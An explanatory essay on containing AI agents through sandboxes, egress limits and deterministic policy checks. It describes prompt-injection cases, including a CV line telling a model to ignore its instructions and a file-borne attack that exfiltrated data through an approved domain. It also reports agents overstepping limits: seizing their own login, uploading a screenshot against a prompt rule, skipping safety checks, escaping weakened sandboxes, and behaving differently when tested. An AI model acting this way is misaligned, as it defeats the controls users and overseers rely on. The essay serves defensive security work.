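# Containing AI agents: sandboxes, blast-radius limits and deterministic policy enforcement

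## What an AI agent can do, and what contains it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools let it edit files, run commands, call other services or spend money, so its mistakes can have effects outside the conversation, such as deleting a user's files. Containment means limiting those effects from outside the agent. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it narrow credentials, cap its spending, and have ordinary code check each action against written rules. The ideas behind these techniques are decades older than AI agents, because engineers faced much the same problem with other programs they could not trust.

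The word "agent" long had no settled meaning. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, adopted the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on controls for agents, builds on this definition in *Agent Safety is a Box*, pointing out that an agent acts on the world only through its tools, not through inference, the step in which the model turns input text into output text.

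### One tool call from start to finish

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its workings in enough detail to trace a single action through the whole loop. Most of Codex is a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, passes on tool calls and returns their results.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The harness sends the model a prompt that lists general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, the current folder, and finally the user's request. One of the tools, named "shell", runs a command on the computer. Its definition has fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

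The model's reply contains a tool call, a request for an action outside the model. In Bolin's example it consists of the tool's name, the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file's contents), a folder, and an identifier for the call. The request is only structured text, and nothing happens on the computer until the harness reads it and runs the command. The harness then appends the output to the conversation under the same identifier and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may reply with another tool call, perhaps one that writes to the file, and the loop continues until the model produces a message for the user instead. One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

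Much of containment happens between the model's request and its execution. The harness can check the request against a rule before running it, and the operating system can restrict what the command reaches once it runs. Neither step requires knowing why the model produced the request.

The return path is also dangerous, because the contents of README.md go into the same prompt as the user's instruction, and a stranger may have written them. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The article contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack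 in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing the form's contents to the database through a separate route, so that the database never interprets them as commands. A language model has no separate route, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it. Codex does attach a role such as "developer" or "user" to each message to indicate how much weight the content should have, but this doesn't enforce a separation between instructions and data.

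### The model, its environment and the content it reaches

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts safeguards into those in the model, those in the environment where the agent runs, and those in the tools and outside content it can reach. These would work very differently in the README example if the file contained a hidden line telling the agent to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address.

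Developers train models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the content an agent reads, write warnings into the prompt, and add classifiers, which are models that flag suspicious text or actions. These are probabilistic defences, which lower the chance of a bad action without excluding it, and an attacker can keep trying. On a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

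The environment determines what happens if the agent does obey. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach. It can be anything from a set of operating-system restrictions on one process to a complete virtual machine. If the credentials file is outside the sandbox, the command to read it fails. Even if the file were inside, an egress control, which limits the outside destinations a sandbox can send data to, would stop the transmission. Unlike training and prompts, which shape what an agent tends to do, these limits restrict what it can do, whether it is following a malicious instruction, honestly misreading the task or acting for a careless user.

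Codex describes its sandbox to the model in a prompt message and enforces permissions with the sandbox itself. Without the message, the agent would probably be clumsier, because it would keep attempting commands that fail. If the sandbox were removed, only the model's inclination to follow the message would limit what the agent does.

Some safeguards on tools and content are deterministic, and others are probabilistic. If an operator gives the agent a read-only database connection, no instruction, hidden or otherwise, can change a record through it. Scanning incoming text for injected instructions is probabilistic, because attackers can always rephrase them. Vetting a tool is not enough either. Anthropic notes that a connector to GitHub, the site where programmers share code, can pass every malware check and still load a README containing injected instructions into the prompt. A tool hosted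 on someone else's server can also change after the operator has approved it.

A claim that an agent runs in a sandbox may be true of only some of its tools. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user adds through MCP, a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

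An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do, whatever the cause, with the access it still has after all these limits. To estimate it for prompt injection, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. The next section discusses whether an operator should care about that outcome when the agent rarely fails, which depends on both damage and probability.

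### Exact enforcement of a bad rule

Deterministic enforcement is a check by ordinary code that always produces the same result for the same action, facts and rules. A policy engine runs the check and allows or refuses the action. Brooker argues for placing the engine in a "box" outside the agent, at the single point through which every tool call must leave, and illustrates the benefit with a customer-service agent that may issue at most one refund per order, for no more than the original price.

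This rule limits the total amount the agent can refund. If the agent handles orders with prices p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its refunds cannot total more than p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. For 1,000 orders averaging $40, the limit is $40,000, and calculating it doesn't require studying the model or predicting new injection techniques. The limit does depend on the check receiving accurate prices and an accurate record of earlier refunds. The rule also doesn't test whether a customer deserves a refund, so an agent could refund every order in full without breaking it.

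A deterministic check guarantees only that the rule is enforced as written. The sample policy Brooker gives, in a language called Cedar, permits one named account to issue any refund below 500. It doesn't count refunds or compare them with the order, so a thousand refunds of 499 would each correctly pass, for a total of 499,000. The sample is only meant to show what a policy looks like, but an operator who copied it would have an exact limit on each refund and none on the total.

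Anthropic describes a case in which a rule of this sort failed. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with a list of approved internet destinations. The list included Anthropic's own service, api.anthropic.com, because the product cannot work without it. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to Anthropic's service under the attacker's key. The egress control worked as written and allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. The entry permitted every function available at that address, including uploads to other people's accounts, though the developers had thought of it only as naming a safe destination.

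### What older computer security contributes

Computer scientists worked out the main concepts behind containment in the 1970s and 1980s, for machines that many people shared. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted staff with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. Anderson assumes that a legitimate user may be hostile and may run any program. He proposes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. He requires any mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

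Anderson found that the commercial systems of the time failed these conditions. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that check while the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as the checker did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. Engineers now call that apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning all the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In Codex, actions taken through an MCP server do not go through the shell sandbox, so the server is part of the trusted computing base for any guarantee about the agent as a whole.

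A reference monitor controls what a program may access, but it is harder to control what the program does with data it is allowed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. The program could leak data through files and messages, but it could also encode information in the bill it produces, or vary how heavily it loads the machine while an accomplice watches the machine's speed. Forbidding the program to call any other program would suffice, but Lampson rejects this rule as impractical. For the least obvious channels, he suggests limiting how much information they can carry, which is easier than closing them. The Cowork upload was a simpler leak, through a channel that the program needs for its normal work, like the bill in Lampson's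 example. An agent with no outside access cannot leak data, but it is also of little use, and most of the difficulty in designing sandboxes comes from the access they have to allow.

The standard source on how much access to grant is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. They justify this mainly as a way to limit damage from accident or error, so it applies to a well-meaning program as much as to a hostile one. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user soon complains, but if the system relies on a list of forbidden things and the designer forgets one, nobody may notice in normal use. A related modern term is to fail closed, which means to refuse an action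 when a control is missing or cannot decide. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case closer to an agent's situation than any of these. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. To record usage statistics, the compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to alter those records named the billing file as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

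A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy writes that the compiler served two masters and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a given write. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have to supply a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would not have a token for them. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that any remedy this complete exists for the model itself. An agent that reads strangers' email and can make payments on its owner's behalf is in the same position as the compiler. Its designers have to decide which payments the surrounding code will allow after the model has mistaken a stranger's instructions for its owner's.

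## Whether the need for limits depends on trust in the agent

An operator who trusts an agent expects it to fail rarely. The expected harm also depends on how much damage a failure would do, which depends on the agent's access. An agent can therefore become both more reliable and more dangerous if its access grows faster than its failure rate falls.

### Probability and damage

For an action that can go wrong in one way, the expected loss is p × D, where p is the probability of failure and D is the damage a failure would do. Anthropic describes the risk of its own deployments in these terms. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered p, while D has grown with the agents' access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants such access routinely.

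Suppose an agent fails on 1% of its tasks, and the worst it can do is ruin a test database worth $1,000. The expected loss is at most $10 per task. A newer model fails on only 0.1% of tasks, so the operator connects it to the live database, where a failure could cost $100,000. The expected loss can now reach $100 per task, ten times the previous maximum, even though the new model fails a tenth as often. If a limit outside the agent caps the damage at $500, the maximum expected loss falls to 50 cents per task. Most failures do less than the worst possible damage, so a more exact estimate would multiply probability by damage for each kind of failure and add up the results.

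The cap also protects the operator against a wrong estimate of p. If the agent fails on every task, the operator loses $500 per task with the cap and up to $100,000 without it. Trust is a belief about p, and a working cap limits the loss to the same maximum even if that belief is wrong.

Small failure rates add up over many actions. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance over 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Microsoft, whose Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, writes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident. At the same failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 300 calls is about 26%.

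Testing can only partly establish that the failure rate is low enough. An agent with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without failing. If it does so, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%, which means any rate above roughly 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 0.1%, and a rate just under that would still give a 63% chance of at least one failure over the next 1,000 actions. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.005%, which would take some 58,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate. The trials would also have to resemble the agent's real work, and an attacker will look for inputs the trials left out.

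### How well-meaning agents fail

An agent's failures depend only partly on its intentions. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic ran an internal security exercise against a colleague who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researcher sent an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and asked the colleague to run a prepared prompt. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

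Claude was doing what its user had asked. Anthropic explains that its defences in the model depend on what the user intends, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the instruction came from the user. A human contractor given the same script, Anthropic adds, would have done the same. Making the agent more loyal to its user would not have helped, but blocking the outgoing transmission or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have. Repeated runs of one prompt do not measure how often phishing works in general, but they show that an agent with a low average failure rate can fail almost every time on a particular input.

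Nobody was trying to deceive the agent in the four incidents that Microsoft reports from its work on Azure SRE Agent. In an early test, the agent was preparing a code change when its temporary GitHub access token expired. It read the source code of its own harness, worked out the login procedure, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens in its files for later use. Deciding what access the agent should have was the harness's job, and the agent had taken it over. (Microsoft has since moved real credentials out of the environment where the agent's code runs.)

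In another incident, an agent was asked to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert. It had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The agent's prompt forbade such uploads, but the network didn't block them. The screenshot was a test image, but the agent could have exposed a customer's data in the same way.

The agent also found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The note was well meant, but the credential was now in two more places that no one would check when replacing old credentials.

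In the fourth incident, the agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its resources. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead without the last two.

A more careful model might well have stopped after the third check. It is less clear that better judgement would have prevented the screenshot upload, which was a competent solution except that it broke a rule. Microsoft concludes that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits. Four incidents are too few to establish such a general claim, and Microsoft doesn't say how many runs went well. The incidents do show that an agent can cause a security failure while trying to be helpful, and even while trying to be careful.

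Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect. Such behaviour may persist as models improve because, according to the company's article on containment, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

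### How often prompt injection succeeds

Through prompt injection, an attacker can also cause failures on purpose. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers try to add one by marking outside text as data, training the model to give it less weight than their own instructions, or scanning it for attacks. In his view, these methods can only reduce the risk.

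David C doubts that anyone will find a complete fix, so he advises designers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. He recommends relying more on ordinary code that constrains the system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

His argument is about whether anyone can rule out prompt injection, so a very low success rate would not contradict it. Measured success rates have fallen a long way. The table shows results for four Claude models on tests by Gray Swan. The first row is from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the second is from Anthropic's containment article. The last two are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes the Opus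 5 system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a new model.

| Claude model | Success on one attempt | Success within repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same test and are directly comparable. The other rows may come from different attacks as well as different models, so Opus 4.8's higher single-attempt rate doesn't show that it was worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

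Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, though by less than the formula for independent actions predicts. At 4.7% per attempt, 100 independent attempts on Opus 4.5 would succeed at least once 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%, probably because failures cluster in certain situations. An agent that always failed in 5% of situations and never in the rest would have an average failure rate of 5% after one attempt or a hundred. The 63% estimate for 1,000 actions is therefore too high for an agent whose failures cluster in this way. Clustering does not help an operator whose task is one of the situations where the agent fails, as the phishing exercise showed. Studies of adaptive attacks, such as the one in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), also find that attackers who keep rewriting an injection can get past defences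 that stop nearly all ready-made ones.

Rates also vary with the model and the setting. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from tests that the company designs and keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the lowest rate on the tracker's prompt injection test was 2.3% within 15 attacks, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model that anyone can download and run. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running Opus 4.8, 31% of the time before additional safeguards engaged. The same model's single-attempt rate in the table is 0.5%.

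Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by making many attempts. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. Of those attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded.

### Many copies of one model

The expected loss is an average, so it can be the same for many small losses as for one enormous one. If a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of one agent fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If the agents instead share a weakness and always fail together, the average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 fail on about one day in a thousand and none fail on the other days. The company might not survive such a day, even if it could easily absorb the losses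 from independent failures.

Copies of one model are likely to fall between these extremes, because they have the same training and often the same prompt and tools. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, almost every run failed in the same way. When staff later posted the prompt that had worked on the company's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. Unlike a single careless person, the agents could all have fallen for the message at once.

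Deployments on this scale already exist. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system.

Containing a shared failure requires a cap on total losses as well as a limit on each agent, since 1,000 agents capped at $500 each could still lose $500,000 between them. Containment software can also have shared weaknesses, because a faulty rule affects every agent behind it. The software still adds protection because it usually fails for different reasons than the model does. If an injection succeeds against the model 2% of the time and the boundary has a usable gap 1% of the time, both fail only 0.02% of the time, provided that the two are independent. The combined protection is much weaker against an attacker who knows about the gap and writes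 the injection to exploit it.

### Checking a boundary and checking a disposition

Customers, auditors and regulators often have to judge an agent they did not build, and a boundary gives them something definite to check. In Brooker's refund example, an auditor who has read the rule and confirmed that every refund passes through it can calculate the maximum loss without studying the model. An auditor can also attempt a forbidden action from inside a sandbox and see whether it fails. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can inspect it.

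How the agent tends to behave is harder to check. Testers have to infer it from samples of behaviour, which may mislead if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2. Anthropic used an AI investigator with access to the model's internal states to review transcripts of automated tests, and a second AI to score them. In 43% of the transcripts, the second AI found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

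These percentages depend on an AI judge's reading of internal signals, and cheema finds the card's wording confusing. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicions make its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of its assessment: test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

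Even a developer with full access to a model can revise its assessment of the model's risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. An operator who had granted access because of the earlier rating would have had reason to reconsider, but a spending cap would have limited losses to the same amount under either rating.

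An outsider can verify a specific claim about refunds, files or network destinations with far less evidence than they would need to conclude that the agent is safe in general. Checking these boundaries can still be difficult. Anderson found that the operating systems of 1972 were already too large to verify. In the Cowork case, anyone could have read the list of approved destinations without realising that one of them accepted uploads to other people's accounts.

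### The case for relying on trust

Critics of external limits can argue that agents' failure rates may fall faster than their access grows. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. Misbehaviour without an attacker has also fallen quickly. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If the failure rate fell tenfold each year while the possible damage tripled, the expected loss would fall by 70% a year. Containment would then take a lot of effort to address a problem that training was already solving.

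The arithmetic is correct, and the prediction may be correct for some uses. But the two factors are linked, because operators grant wider access when they see failure rates fall. The evidence for extremely low rates is also weaker than it looks. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, zero successful attacks would rule out only rates above about 2.3%. And a model that resists every injected instruction can still send out credentials when its own user has been deceived. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic's own documentation for managed agents states that model behaviour is not a security control.

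Another argument is based on a comparison between agents and people. Hospitals let surgeons make irreversible decisions, and companies give senior administrators control over entire computer systems. They do so because these people have earned trust, and because rules written in advance cannot replace their judgement. An agent with a long, good record would seem to deserve the same treatment.

Organisations put controls on even the people they trust. Microsoft points out that human operators work with narrowly defined accounts, temporary access, network boundaries, change control and audit trails. The comparison supports giving an agent more authority as its record grows, and it counts against requiring approval for every step, which few organisations would impose on a senior employee. However, an agent's record is a weaker guide than a person's because an operator can replace the model behind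 the agent overnight. The agent can also take hundreds of actions before anyone notices a mistake.

The strongest practical objection is that limits reduce the useful work an agent can do. Microsoft observes that the authority that makes an agent risky also makes it useful, and that if a person must approve every significant action, they are still operating the system "one click at a time". Brooker values agents because they can handle cases that nobody planned for, and a rule written in advance may block those cases. When claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, runs code in a temporary environment on the company's servers, the blast radius is minimal, but the agent has no access to the user's files and no lasting workspace. These losses are easy to overlook because incident reports cover only the damage that agents do.

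Some limits partly make up for the work they prevent by reducing the need for supervision. Anthropic argues that an operator can let an agent work unattended inside a tight boundary. Microsoft likewise says that it moved its controls out of the agent's reach to give the agent more autonomy. Both companies sell agents and have an interest in this conclusion, and neither gives a figure for the work its boundaries prevent. The argument is most convincing where a boundary replaces constant approvals. It is weaker where the agent would otherwise have worked freely, because the boundary then adds a restriction without removing any supervision.

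### When a restriction pays for itself

Suppose an agent's actions fail at a rate p, and a limit reduces the damage from a failure from D to C but loses or delays work worth k per action. The limit is worth having, on average, when p × (D − C) is greater than k, which means p must be above k / (D − C).

A limit that costs $1 per action and would prevent $100,000 of damage in a failure is worth its cost if the agent fails more than once in 100,000 actions. Showing that the agent fails less often than that would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Few operators could run that many realistic tests, so they would rarely have enough evidence to justify removing the limit. If the limit prevented only $100 of damage, the break-even failure rate would be 1%, and about 300 trials without a failure would be enough to show that the agent did not need it. Trust in the agent can therefore decide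 whether a limit is needed when the potential damage is small, but it becomes harder to rely on as the damage grows.

The argument from probability and damage doesn't determine the size of k, so it cannot prove that any particular restriction is worthwhile. Removing a permission that the agent never uses has almost no effect on its work, but forbidding changes to a database removes all the value of an agent whose job is to keep that database up to date. The formula also assumes that the limit reduces the damage to C, which depends on the limit's design and on whether the agent can reach the same result by another route.

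## Isolating the agent's code, files and network access

An agent can get around checks on individual commands, because a permitted command may start other programs. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, points out in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that the harness can neither see nor control what those programs do once they are running. Operating-system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

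*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for Apple computers, reports anecdotal evidence that most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox. An agent run this way has the same access to the computer as its user.

### From process limits to virtual machines

A program can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw may escape every limit the kernel enforces. The host is the machine that runs the sandbox, and types of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

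Process limits, the lightest type of isolation, are extra rules that the kernel applies to one process and everything it starts. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make, and Landlock restricts which files it can use. Bubblewrap starts a process inside namespaces, which give it a separate view of the machine's files, network and other processes. Processes restricted in these ways still share the host's kernel. They start in milliseconds and let the agent use the tools already on the computer, which suits a developer who wants help with a local project. But the agent works on the developer's real files, so a rule that allows too much exposes them.

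A container packages a program with its own files and software libraries. On Linux it combines namespaces with control groups, which cap the memory and processor time a program can use. To the program, the container looks like a separate machine, but the host's kernel still handles the program's system calls. Someone has to build and update the package, but every job then starts from the same known state. Containers suit automated testing and other repeatable work on code that is unlikely to attack the kernel.

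gVisor puts another program between the container and the host. This program acts as a kernel, handling most system calls itself and making a much smaller range of calls to the real one. The extra step slows programs that read and write a lot, and some software depends on kernel features that gVisor lacks. It suits a service that runs short jobs for many customers on shared servers.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, separates it from the host. The two still share the processor, the hypervisor and any folder the operator connects. The drawbacks are a slower start and the memory needed for a second operating system. A microVM reduces both startup time and memory use by leaving out most of the virtual hardware. Docker, which made containers popular, uses microVMs for coding agents. According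 to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each agent gets its own microVM and Linux kernel, so it can install packages and run tests without reaching the host's processes. Virtual machines suit agents that run unfamiliar code, or whose users cannot judge what a command will do.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured some of these differences in five products on one Linux server, using each product's default settings. The last column of the table comes from running a short data-analysis script 100 times.

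| Type of isolation | Kernel visible from inside | Device entries visible from inside | Different system calls made to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container (one product) | The host's | 268 | 62 |
| gVisor | A synthetic one | 15 | 41 |
| MicroVM (three products) | Its own | 116–170 | 8–25 |

The order of strength isn't strict. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted how many of 14 kernel features linked to known types of escape were reachable from inside. They found 5 for gVisor, 11 for the container and between 7 and 12 for the microVMs, so every microVM did worse than gVisor on this measure and one did worse than the container. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and they decline to give an overall ranking.

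The study found that the most important variable for an operator was which version of the isolation software a product installs. The software's developers usually published a fix on the day a flaw became public. Some products passed the fix on at once, but one had not updated its version for more than 471 days. One microVM engine had no published flaws, but it also had no academic studies or continuous automated testing, so the absence of published flaws is weak evidence that it is safe. The study covers an operator running untrusted code on its own server, and doesn't test whether one customer's code can reach another's.

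Research prototypes give some idea of how much time these protections take. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party tools from one another and adds less than 30% to the running time of most queries tested. Another prototype, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the last saved state, so it can undo an agent's work in a few milliseconds. This helps after a mistaken deletion but cannot recall data that has already left the sandbox.

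### Scoring a sandbox

Two products can both be "sandboxed" and protect quite different things. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which appeared in March 2026, therefore scores each product separately on seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over destructive actions, and logging. A strength score from 0 to 4 indicates how hard each layer is to bypass:

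- **0:** There is no enforcement.
- **1:** Enforcement depends on cooperation. For example, a setting may ask programs to send their traffic through a proxy (an intermediary that can inspect it), but a program can ignore the setting.
- **2:** Software enforces the limit. The agent's code cannot switch it off from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- **3:** The kernel enforces the limit, and nothing can undo it once it applies. Landlock, seccomp and namespaces belong here.
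- **4:** The resource does not exist inside the sandbox, as with a virtual machine that has no network device.

E2B, a service that runs agents' code in microVMs, scores 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because it stores them where the agent can read them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains that the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. E2B scores 4, 2 and 1 respectively, so it fails despite having one of the strongest types of isolation. georgebuilds calls the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and readable credentials "a false sense of security".

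To fill such gaps, georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the highest score in each layer. This is optimistic because it assumes the stronger control covers everything the weaker one did and that the second product doesn't open a new route. The scale also gives microVMs a 4 even though their default settings and updates differ widely.

The taxonomy is a first version that the community has not yet reviewed. Writing in TechRadar, the chief executive of Coder notes that nearly all its scores come from documentation rather than testing. He has a commercial interest in the subject, since Coder sells development environments. He also points out that the taxonomy omits how quickly an alert reaches a person and what the operator can do once containment has failed.

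### Three designs for different users

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation for each of its three main agent products. Claude.ai runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user's computer is not involved, so the main risks are to Anthropic's systems and to other customers. The company focused most of its review on the newer software it had built around gVisor, reasoning that gVisor itself had already withstood years of attacks.

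Claude Code needs the developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's computer. At first it asked permission before every write, command or network connection, and within weeks users were approving requests without paying much attention. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files, write inside the project folder, and run most commands there without asking. The sandbox blocks network access by default.

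Permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use in 2025, a figure that measures interruptions rather than harm. Users may examine the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic gives no figure for that. In another article, Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who cannot be expected to judge a shell command. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and connects only the folders the user selects. The user can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions, and credentials stay on the host. The agent can still damage files in any folder it is allowed to change. Another drawback is that a full virtual machine has to start before any code can run.

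Anthropic concludes that the strength of isolation should match the user's ability to supervise. This explains why Cowork has a stronger boundary than Claude Code, but it doesn't account for what is at stake on each machine. A developer's computer often holds passwords and access keys for a company's servers. In the phishing exercise described earlier, one of Anthropic's own employees ran the malicious prompt. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for coding agents too, though not as a mandatory control.

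### The harness and the boundary

A sandbox can enclose the whole agent or only the code it runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that IronClaw runs individual tools in a restricted environment, while NemoClaw puts the entire agent in a sandbox.

Whether the harness runs inside or outside the sandbox determines what can grant exceptions. Claude Code's harness runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction, or a tired user's approval, can lead the harness to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the harness inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception.

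Under this arrangement, Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and could not even help the user fix the fault. Anthropic moved the harness to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the agent's code can access.

That guarantee covers only the code the agent runs. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the connectors that link the agent to other programs, onto the host because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine and some had to communicate with databases and other software on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The connectors have to enforce their own limits, as they do in Codex.

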